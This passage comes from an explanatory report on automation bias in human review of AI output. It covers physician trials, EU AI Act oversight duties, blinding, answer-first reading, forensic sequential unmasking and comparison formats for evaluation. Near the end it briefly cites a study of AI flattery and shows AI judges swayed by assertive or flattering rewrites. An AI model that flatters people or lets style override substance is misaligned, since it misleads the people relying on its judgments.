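AI literacy courses aim more directly at the errors reviewers make. Qazi and colleagues' 2025 study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as any conventional sources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The other 22 received unaltered recommendations.

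Each doctor had to suggest diagnoses, give the evidence for and against them, and propose next steps. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (2025), they also earned points for naming the most likely diagnosis. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The group given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 8 to 20 points. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, and the second group's 76.1%.

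These averages include the three cases for which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors with flawed advice must have scored only about 62% on the other three. The doctors didn't have to look at the recommendations, but about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

The trial shows that doctors remained vulnerable after 20 hours of instruction, which is more than many employers would probably offer. It doesn't show how much the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points too, or they might have lost 30, in which case the course would have prevented about half of the damage. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to assign the course at random, then give trained and untrained doctors the same mix of sound and flawed advice so they could count both false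 alarms and misses. Qazi and colleagues have since run a second trial, which added cues to the interface.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that wrong information may explain the effect whatever its source. Doctors would presumably also do worse if a colleague misled them or a laboratory sent back the wrong blood results, and that wouldn't be automation bias. The trial's registration treats a bigger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias, but the gap alone can't show why the doctors went wrong. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some doctors the same errors under a colleague's name. A third group that worked without advice would show whether doctors do worse with flawed advice than with none.

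A miss does patients the same harm whatever caused it, but the cause matters for the choice of training. If doctors trust machines in particular too much, lessons about how language models fail should help. If they would accept any plausible but mistaken suggestion, they need practice in testing a diagnosis against the evidence, which is closer to the training in the debiasing games.

### What EU law requires

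The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on awareness and competence to protect people from automation bias. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, credit scoring and public services. Article 14 requires the companies that provide these systems to enable people to oversee them effectively and to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

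Article 4 of the Act as published in 2024 also placed a more general duty on providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. In 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments to encourage literacy, so employers should check the amended text before relying on the 2024 wording.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that deployers should share the provider's duty to enable awareness of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person must check, how much time they get and whether they answer for mistakes, all of which can contribute to the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can plausibly be read as giving deployers a share of the duty.

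They also see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet the duty just by adding a notice. Nothing in the research on training suggests that a notice would be enough. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which they take to mean that providers must adopt measures that make the bias less likely. Some of these measures, such as giving people fewer cases, may not make reviewers more aware of the bias. A law that concentrates on one bias might also encourage providers to push reviewers towards rejecting correct outputs.

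The duty would be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely proves that a reviewer was biased. People may also disagree about which decision was right. Laux and Ruschemeier imagine a hiring system whose provider considers selection fair if every group's rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. From ten men and ten women, it invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test, but a reviewer might still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on the provider's threshold. For now, they expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention such as approvals that came too fast.

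Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards accompanying the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They suggest the gold standard might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, though they doubt regulators would demand anything so expensive. Planted errors could provide some of the same evidence more cheaply, at least for tasks with clear right answers.

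Most of these duties don't apply yet. A regulation adopted in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as education and credit scoring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), but left the obligation of human oversight unchanged. The Act will take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act* timeline). Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes mainly bought the EU more time.

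The Act goes beyond awareness and imposes a structural constraint when systems identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

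Requiring two people to confirm each match should help even if neither has learned to resist automation bias. Suppose each checker accepts 20% of false matches and rejects 10% of true ones. If they judge independently, the pair will confirm only 4% of false matches but will also reject 19% of true ones. The benefit would be smaller if both mistook the same resemblance for a match, or if both assumed the system was probably right.

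## Hiding the AI's answer, its source and other cues

Two people who check a face match can't judge it fully independently if both already know that the system found one. Blind presentation withholds such cues, either permanently or until the reviewer has answered. In the emissions task, the software could delay the AI's figure, hide its source or remove the company's name in case the reviewer thinks well of the company. Each method blocks a different bias but also removes something useful.

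| What the reviewer can't see | Bias it blocks | Useful information it removes |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer, until the reviewer records one | Anchoring and automation bias in the first judgment | Help in noticing what the reviewer would overlook |
| Who or what produced the output | Automation bias, and reluctance to take a machine's advice | Knowledge of how that source tends to fail |
| Facts about the person judged | The reviewer's own prejudice | Relevant context, and signs that the AI has discriminated |

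### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested answer-first review on a task that needs no expertise. They showed 199 people online photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals, and in the rest it suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

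Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others used one of three designs that Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for devices such as checklists that interrupt quick, habitual thinking:

- In the answer-first design, participants chose without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their choice.
- In the waiting design, a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.
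- In the on-request design, participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

A further group worked without AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced misses considerably, but their users still did much worse on these meals than people with no AI. Across all meals, the designs brought no significant gain. Judging from the averages, people using them found the right ingredient in roughly 67% of the meals where the AI was correct, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that forcing made people rely less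 on both correct and wrong advice.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a half-minute pause, during which people may also form their own view.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The less they liked and trusted a design, the better they tended to do when the AI's advice was wrong, though this is only a correlation. They were almost as willing to use the forcing designs as the simpler ones, with average ratings of 3.6 and 3.8 out of 5, and the difference could be chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) still warns that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

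Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The benefit was more even for finding the right ingredient alone, where success rose from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. High scorers liked and trusted the forcing designs less.

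*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a less encouraging experiment with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing can even worsen automation bias.

### Reading order in medical imaging

Radiologists call it concurrent reading when the AI's findings appear with the scan, and second reading when they appear after the radiologist has finished reading it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both methods with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the results.

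The software put a red triangle beside any finding that the AI gave a confidence of at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. The answer-first group reported 25% and 40%. That group hardly changed its answers after seeing the triangles, so its 15-point rise probably reflects clearer signs in the images. The other group's rise was 13 points larger, a rough measure of how strongly a triangle swayed them.

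The triangles had much less influence on findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, 67% of the concurrent readers' diagnoses agreed with it, compared with 65% in the answer-first group. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the urgent ones.

When their first answer differed from the AI's, radiologists in the answer-first group revised it only about 5% of the time, most often to add a finding the AI had flagged. They were less likely than the concurrent readers to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they rated its advice as less useful. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research on why people resist reversing a decision, including the effort they have already spent on it and the regret they may feel if the change turns out badly. Radiologists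 who answer first may therefore anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's.

That can lower overall accuracy if the AI is good. On findings where experts usually agree, the answer-first group was right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the concurrent readers. When the AI was right, the answer-first group scored 94% and the concurrent readers 96%. At these rates, answering first would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. With so few radiologists, though, these small differences could easily be due to chance.

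An organisation could still use the AI's answer by sending the disagreements to a second radiologist. This experiment would have produced about four disagreements per X-ray, so the organisation would have to send only those about serious findings.

Answering first did not take longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individual speeds varied widely. Studies of chest scans suggest that answering first usually does take longer. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of research on lung nodules, reading time went down with concurrent reading and up with second reading. Two of the studies compared the methods and found that radiologists detected about two percentage points more of the nodules with second reading. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of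 Thoracic Imaging, also describes concurrent reading as faster and slightly less accurate, but calls the evidence limited and the results varied.

### Shuffling the AI's list of candidates

Some systems offer a list of possible answers, and the order of the list can sway the reviewer too. Police fingerprint software compares a print from a crime scene with a database and returns the most similar prints, best match first, each with a score. An examiner then decides whether any of them comes from the same finger.

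In an experiment published in 2012, the psychologist Itiel Dror and three colleagues slipped 3,680 such lists, each with 15 prints, into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners. They varied the position of the matching print, when there was one. Its position affected how often the examiners wrongly ruled it out or called it inconclusive. When examiners identified the wrong print, it was more likely to be near the top of the list, even if the true match was further down.

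This makes the usual order risky when the culprit's prints aren't in the database. The first print on the list then belongs to an innocent person with a similar print, and its position makes a false match more likely. Shuffling the list keeps the closest lookalike from always coming first. Examiners may still pay more attention to whatever comes first, but their errors will no longer follow the computer's ranking.

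Shuffling can also lead examiners to miss true matches. If the software usually puts the true match first, an examiner working down the list finds it almost immediately. In a shuffled list of 15, the match is in eighth place on average, and an examiner who stops early will often miss it. Misses are already much more common than false matches. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, cite rates of 7.5% and 0.1% from an American study. A shuffled list therefore needs a rule that examiners compare every print on it. In 2023, the Dutch national police, whose system Gibb and Riemen describe, were considering shuffling their lists and removing the scores, but wanted more research first.

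The case for removing scores is weaker. The fingerprint examiners' decisions did not depend on the scores, and an experiment on face recognition had mixed results. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 members of the public compared a criminal's photograph with three candidates, all presumably innocent. Each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as looking most like the criminal, but were no more likely to identify that person as the culprit.

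A cue can evidently change how people rate something without changing their verdict. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* likewise reports that trainee radiologists gave higher likelihood scores with AI assistance, but that the AI had no significant effect on the final categories. An organisation that measures only ratings could therefore overestimate how much hiding a score would change people's verdicts.

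Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the scores until the examiner has recorded a decision. They also mention adding the faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had already died. These faces would work like planted errors, because anyone who picked one would certainly be wrong.

### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have developed the most detailed rules for deciding what an examiner sees and when. Stewart and Kukucka describe an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. When told that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, they changed 17% of their judgments. Experience may offer little protection against such information. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study that directly compared experts with novices, and it found that misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators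 as much as students.

A laboratory can keep a confession from a fingerprint examiner, who doesn't need it to compare prints. But the examiner does need the suspect's print, and someone who has seen a clear print may start to find its features in a smudged one from the crime scene. In 2004 the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield from a fingerprint, and Gibb and Riemen list this kind of confirmation bias among the causes that a later review found.

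Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner works from the evidence to the suspect:

1. The examiner studies the crime scene print alone and documents its features.
2. The examiner records how confident they are in this analysis, for example by marking features green, yellow or red.
3. The examiner sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
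4. The examiner may revise the first analysis, but only within set limits, and documents every change.

An earlier version of the procedure allowed unlimited changes as long as examiners documented them. Dror and colleagues objected that documentation makes bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete any. It could also let examiners change tentative judgments freely, but require a colleague's blind review for changes to confident ones, or forbid those changes altogether.

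The Dutch police have built much of this into their software. One examiner starts the search and another assesses the results. When there is a possible match, two more examiners analyse the crime scene print independently, and each sees the candidate's print only after finishing that analysis. The software blocks them from opening each other's work, and examiners don't handle cases from their own region.

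A later version, LSU-E, applies the idea to other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. In an example from *Biased and Biasing*, a detective following the same principle would watch camera footage before reading what eyewitnesses said.

In the emissions task, a reviewer would mark the relevant cell of the table, enter a figure and rate their confidence before seeing the AI's figure. If the reviewer is certain that the answer is 38,900 but wants to change it after seeing the AI's 41,200, the software could pass the table to a colleague who hasn't seen either figure.

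The comparison with forensic work only goes so far. Examiners compare a suspect's print with the evidence, whereas an AI's answer is a second opinion about the evidence and may be better than the reviewer's. Limiting revisions makes sense if reviewers abandon sound answers as soon as the AI disagrees, but it would not have helped the veterinary radiologists, who almost never changed their minds even though the AI was more accurate.

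### Hiding who or what produced the output

Researchers can isolate the influence of a source by presenting the same work with and without its label. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a radiologist or an AI read each mammogram first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then reviewed the boxes and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. For a random half of the cases, they knew whether the first reader was a person or the AI.

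Hiding the source reduced how often the radiologists corrected a first reader's mistake, from 19.1% of cases to 13.6%. The study's abstract attributes this difference to learning that the first reader was an AI, but the results section attributes it to knowing the first reader's identity in general. The radiologists' final decisions were also correct more often when they knew the source.

The label was useful because this AI raised a lot of false alarms. It correctly cleared about 72% of breasts without cancer, compared with 85% for the human first readers. The reviewing radiologists had received a summary of its performance and common mistakes. A reviewer who knows that an AI often marks harmless calcium deposits can dismiss a box around one more confidently. If the AI had raised few false alarms but missed cancers, the same suspicion of its boxes might have done harm. Even here, the reviewers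 dismissed 13 boxes that correctly marked cancers.

Sossavi and colleagues also found that reviewers were about twice as likely to correct an equally wrong first reading if it came from the AI rather than a human. They interpret this as greater scrutiny of the AI, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Reviewers corrected 63% of its false alarms over large calcium deposits but only 21% of those over benign masses. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing reviewers identical mistakes, some labelled as the AI's and others as a human's.

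In other settings, the label may mainly trigger prejudice. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* reports a preference for a psychiatrist's clinical advice over an AI's in depression care, and suggests that mental shortcuts may have contributed to it. If doctors reject sound advice because of its label, hiding the label should help. Websites where people vote between two chatbots' answers hide the chatbots' names for a similar reason.

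Source blinding therefore suits tasks where the output contains everything the reviewer needs to judge it. It would undermine training in a particular system's known errors, because reviewers couldn't tell when to apply what they had learned. It also works only if the outputs come from a mixture of sources, because reviewers whose whole queue comes from one AI know the source without a label.

### Hiding facts about the person judged

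Some bias comes from the reviewers themselves. In the European Commission's experiment, participants preferred German applicants even without AI grades. Hiding the applicants' nationality would have blocked that preference.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested this remedy fairly directly at a computer science conference where four experts reviewed each paper. Two of them could see the authors' names and institutions, and two could not. Compared with reviewers who could not see this information, those who could had 1.63 times the odds of recommending acceptance for papers by famous authors, 1.58 times for papers from top universities and 2.10 times for papers from top companies.

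Both groups judged the same papers, so the difference can't be due to better writing or more interesting results from famous authors. Favoring famous authors could still be partly rational if reputation predicts something that a reviewer can't check on the page, such as whether the authors ran their experiments carefully. But blinding removed an advantage that new authors could do nothing about.

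The evidence from orchestras is better known but weaker. From the 1970s, many American orchestras began to audition musicians behind a screen, so that the jury could hear but not see them. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, compared how the same musicians fared with and without a screen, and concluded that screens helped women to advance and be hired. Their often-quoted estimate is that a screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminary rounds by 50%.

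The statistician Andrew Gelman and other critics have pointed out that the estimates are very uncertain. In a simple comparison, women did worse relative to men when there was a screen. Goldin and Rouse thought this was because screens had encouraged less accomplished women to audition, so they compared the same musicians' results with and without a screen. But few musicians had auditioned both ways, and even by this method the screen appeared to hurt women in the semi-finals. The study doesn't establish that screens greatly benefit women, though its results are compatible with a large benefit.

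An organisation can test whether its own reviewers need this kind of blinding by planting cases that differ only in the person's identity. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes a similar test, in which participants used summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline to decide whether to send medical help or contact the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. If reviewers' decisions change with identity, and identity has no bearing on the right decision, there is a good case for hiding it.

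If an AI model has already marked women down, hiding applicants' gender from the reviewer does not correct the bias. It also prevents the reviewer from noticing that most of the rejected applicants are women. Someone outside the review team therefore needs to keep the hidden details and compare the results for each group.

### How blinding fails

Reviewers may be able to guess hidden information from other cues. Some orchestras laid carpet on the stage because footsteps could reveal whether a musician was a woman. In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, removing the names would not have hidden the applicants' race, because memberships of ethnic associations also signalled it. Reviewers may likewise recognise an AI's writing by its length or layout. Sossavi and colleagues avoided this by displaying every first reader's marks as the same plain boxes.

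A tester can detect such leaks by asking reviewers to guess the source after each verdict. If half of the outputs come from an AI, a reviewer with no clue has about a 3% chance of guessing 60 or more out of 100 correctly. Reviewers may also score high by attributing bad work to the AI rather than by recognizing its style, so the tester should look at planted outputs that are all correct. If reviewers reject more of those they believe to be AI-written, the blinding has leaked and the old prejudice still affects their verdicts.

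Answer-first review fails when reviewers enter an arbitrary answer just to see the AI's, and overall accuracy may not reveal this. In the veterinary experiment, the form started with "no" for every finding, and only about 7% of the possible findings were present. A radiologist who submitted the form unchanged would have missed every finding but still been right about 93% of the time, compared with 90% for the answer-first group.

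Reviewers who give careless first answers are likely to spend very little time on a case before seeing the AI's answer, catch few planted errors and often switch to the AI's answer. The veterinary radiologists rarely switched, so they were evidently making real diagnoses. An organisation could discourage carelessness by scoring the first answer as well as the final one, or by requiring a written reason for the first answer.

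Blinding can also hide information the reviewer needs. Someone checking an AI's advice about medication can't see that a dose is too high for a child if the process has removed the patient's age. Forensic scientists have argued about this for years. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes the objection that context makes examiners' decisions more accurate, and a reply by William Thompson. He used a mathematical model of the forensic process to show that irrelevant information can make examiners too ready to declare a match, which greatly increases the risk of convicting an innocent person.

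Stewart and Kukucka add that an examiner can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. If a suspect's criminal record persuades an examiner to call an unclear print a match, and the jury then hears about both the record and the match, the record counts twice. This is a strong reason to blind reviewers who supply one piece of evidence to somebody else, but a weaker reason to blind those who make the final decision and have to take everything relevant into account.

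Revealing information in stages lets an organisation check which facts are useful. Suppose reviewers record a verdict before and after they learn the patient's age. If the second verdict is more often correct, they should be told the age from the start, or at least before they finish. If the second verdict is no more accurate but becomes less favourable to one group of patients, showing the age does harm. Both comparisons need cases with known answers.

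## Making reviewers compare instead of rate

An organisation can't hide every fact that might bias a reviewer. A committee deciding on a colleague's promotion, for example, already knows the colleague. But the organisation can still use a forced comparison, in which reviewers have to weigh options against each other instead of judging each one alone. In the emissions task, the software could show 41,200 and 38,900 together and ask which is the 2023 figure. To answer, the reviewer has to check the year above the column, because that is what distinguishes the two numbers. A reviewer who saw only 41,200 might just confirm that it appears somewhere in the table.

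### Why a second candidate changes the verdict

People who judge an option on its own may measure it against a stereotype or a private standard. A second option gives them a reference point on the attributes the two share. In one experiment, people who saw only one serving of ice cream would pay more for a small portion in an overfilled tub than for a larger portion in a big, underfilled one. Those who saw both would pay more for the larger portion.

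In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2012, published in a journal in 2016), Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman cite that experiment and test whether the same thing happens in hiring. Students first did two rounds of either sums or word-search puzzles. Then 554 students acted as employers. They saw a candidate's gender and first-round score, and knew that the average score was 10. They earned a dollar for each correct answer their chosen candidate had given in the second round. Some employers saw one candidate, who had scored 9 or 10. Others saw a man and a woman together, one of whom had scored 9 and the other 10. All employers could instead take a random person from the pool.

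The results for sums, a task that people associate with men, were striking:

| Share of employers who chose | Candidate seen alone | Candidates seen together |
|---|---|---|
| The man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |
| The woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |

Employers choosing at random would have picked a given candidate half the time when they saw one and a third of the time when they saw two. The woman therefore gained ground even though she had more competition. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers who saw a below-average candidate alone chose them, compared with about 8% of those who saw two candidates. The stereotype gave employers no useful information, because men and women did about equally well in the second round.

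In the experiment, comparing candidates made employers rely more on scores, but the evidence that it made them rely less on gender is weaker. When Bohnet and colleagues estimated both changes together, only the change in reliance on scores was statistically significant. The employers who saw two candidates also never saw a man and a woman with the same score, so the experiment can't show whether gender would have decided a tie.

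Seeing candidates together doesn't always help. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, the professionals also chose between pairs of applicants, and those without AI still favoured women and Germans. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw five résumés at once and still copied a biased AI. Comparison probably works best when the options differ on something relevant and directly comparable, such as a test score.

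A recent study found a smaller effect in real promotion decisions. Masters-Waage, Madera and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure*, examined 1,804 decisions at six American universities. In about half of them, the department was considering at least one other candidate for the same rank in the same year. Among Black and Hispanic candidates, the share of negative votes was about 9 percentage points lower for those in this group than for those considered alone. Among white and Asian candidates, it was 3 points higher, which also narrowed the gap.

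The universities didn't randomly assign candidates to be considered alone or in the same year as another candidate, but the timing depended mostly on fixed promotion schedules, and the result held after the researchers accounted for research output and department size. Having another candidate that year did not significantly change the racial gap in unanimous votes, however. Based on its effect on votes, the researchers estimate that it made a Black or Hispanic candidate about 16% more likely to be promoted, but a direct test on final decisions found no significant effect. It also didn't change how women fared relative to men, though these votes showed no gender gap in the first place.

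The departments also didn't have to choose between the candidates, or even discuss them at the same meeting, so a real forced comparison might have had a different effect. Of 285 professors who had served on promotion committees, 17% thought considering candidates together would help Black and Hispanic colleagues, while 43% thought considering them separately would.

### Ratings, pairwise choices and best-worst scaling

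AI developers face the same choice of format when they pay people to judge their models' outputs. They use these judgments to train new models and to find out which model is better. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about this kind of training, developers commonly train on rankings and often keep ratings as supplementary data.

| Format | What the reviewer does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
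|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores each output alone, for example from 1 to 5 | Shows whether an output is good enough | Reviewers use the scale differently |
| Pairwise choice without ties | Picks the better of two outputs | Needs no common scale | Creates a winner even when the outputs are equal |
| Pairwise choice with ties | Picks one output or calls them equal | Can record that neither is better | Frequent ties can hide small differences |
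| Best-worst scaling | Picks the best and worst of a small set | Gives several comparisons at once | Doesn't show whether even the best is acceptable |

Reviewers usually agree more when they compare items than when they rate them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways, with five experts for each type of painting. Agreement was 0.795 for pairwise choices and 0.697 for ratings, on a scale where 1 means that the experts ranked the paintings identically. The experts made about 12 times as many choices as ratings, but agreement was still higher for choices when the researchers equalised the numbers.

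The rankings could not show how good any painting was, since the winner of every comparison might still be mediocre. Zhao and colleagues therefore used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as reference points, and placed the others relative to them. An organisation that needs to know whether an AI's medical summaries are safe, and not just which summary is safer, would need similar reference points.

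Professional translators gained less from just choosing between two outputs. In Song, Riley and colleagues' *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), the same translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or only chose the better of two. The table gives their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

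| | One translation, errors marked | Two translations, better one chosen | Two translations, errors marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The largest gain came from having translators compare two translations and mark the errors in each. When two English-to-German translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both 79% of the time if they saw them side by side and 45% if they saw them separately. They also found accuracy errors in Chinese-to-English translations that they had missed before. The researchers had collected the single-translation judgments a year earlier for another project, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Choosing between translations without marking errors cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time.

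Cost becomes a problem when there are many outputs. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) gives the number of comparisons needed for *m* reviewers to judge every pair of *n* texts:

comparisons = m × n(n − 1)/2

Comparing every pair would take one reviewer 1,225 comparisons for 50 texts and 499,500 for 1,000. Reviewers can skip many of these pairs. Zhao and colleagues' experts judged half of the pairs, and a simulation suggested that this gave almost the same ranking as judging them all.

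It isn't clear which format is faster per judgment. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparing image captions was quicker and more consistent than rating them. But Goldberger and Rudi cite evidence in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) that ratings can be cheaper and easier. The length of the material may matter. Captions take seconds to read, but comparing two long reports means reading both and remembering the first. When Song and colleagues' translators compared texts side by side, they agreed most on the shortest passages.

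Best-worst scaling gets more information from each answer. If a reviewer picks the best and worst of four outputs, the only unknown is the order of the middle two, so the answer settles five of the six possible comparisons. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) gives the usual score:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

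An output that appears in eight sets and is judged the best in five and the worst in one scores 0.5. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a study of AI flattery, used 718 of these judgments to measure how intense different pieces of praise were. It cites 2017 research that found the method more consistent than direct ratings for fine distinctions.

An organisation can also start with ratings and then switch to comparisons. Goldberger and Rudi model a decision-maker with a limited budget who wants to find the best few items in a large pool. Early comparisons often waste effort, because learning which of the two worst job applicants is better doesn't help decide whom to hire. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can narrow the pool to the plausible candidates, and comparisons can then separate those that are close. In simulations, their method of choosing the next judgment did better than the few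 existing alternatives.

### Removing the effect of style

Comparing two outputs highlights every difference between them, including irrelevant ones. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, showed this with AI judges. They rewrote the losing answer in pairs of chatbot answers to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts. The judges then reversed their preference in about 35% of pairwise choices, but in only 9% of cases when they scored each answer separately.

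A reversal may correct a wrong verdict, so Tripathi and colleagues ran another test in which software could check which answer followed the instructions. The judges often picked the better answer when both had a neutral style. When the worse answer sounded assertive, their pairwise choices became much less accurate, but their separate scores remained about as accurate.

These were 2024 models, and people might react differently. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) found instead that comparisons by a panel of five newer models matched people's emotional ratings of news items better than direct scores did, by 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points. That study did not add misleading style to the items. Comparison may therefore be more accurate than direct scoring for ordinary material but easier to manipulate.

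Statisticians can remove some of the influence of style afterwards. The Bradley-Terry model turns pairwise choices into a strength for each competitor. The log-odds of A beating B, which are the logarithm of the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses, equal the difference between their strengths:

log-odds(A beats B) = strength of A − strength of B

probability(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

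To account for length, the model needs one more term:

log-odds(A beats B) = strength of A − strength of B + length effect

The length effect is positive when A's answer is longer and reviewers favour long answers. The model estimates it from all the votes, based partly on whether the same chatbot wins more often when its answer is longer.

Suppose chatbot A wins 60% of its comparisons with B. Its log-odds of winning are ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.405. If the extra length of A's answers contributes 0.30 of that, or roughly three quarters, the remaining 0.105 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

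Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, uses this kind of adjustment when it ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. In August 2024 it introduced a ranking that adjusts for length, headings, lists and bold text, and in 2025 it made the adjusted ranking the default. In its first analysis, length mattered far more than the other features.

The adjustment can remove too much. If an answer is longer because it includes a necessary warning, the adjustment may treat some of the warning's value as an effect of length and remove it. It can also remove too little, because the model can correct only for features that somebody has measured, and a confident tone is harder to measure than length.

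Style is sometimes part of the work being judged. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, tests AI on professional tasks such as writing legal briefs and making slide presentations. Experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which, and pick the better one or call them equal. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons, and OpenAI noted its strength in formatting and layout. A client would reasonably care about a presentation's layout, so adjusting the results to remove its influence would make them less useful.

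The treatment of ties affects these figures. In *Command A* (2025), a report on one of its models, the AI company Cohere counts a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

If ties count as wins, a model that wins 35% of comparisons, ties 15% and loses 50% has a win rate of 50%, which might look like parity with the professionals. Its rate is 42.5% under Cohere's formula.

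### Showing reviewers the case for both answers

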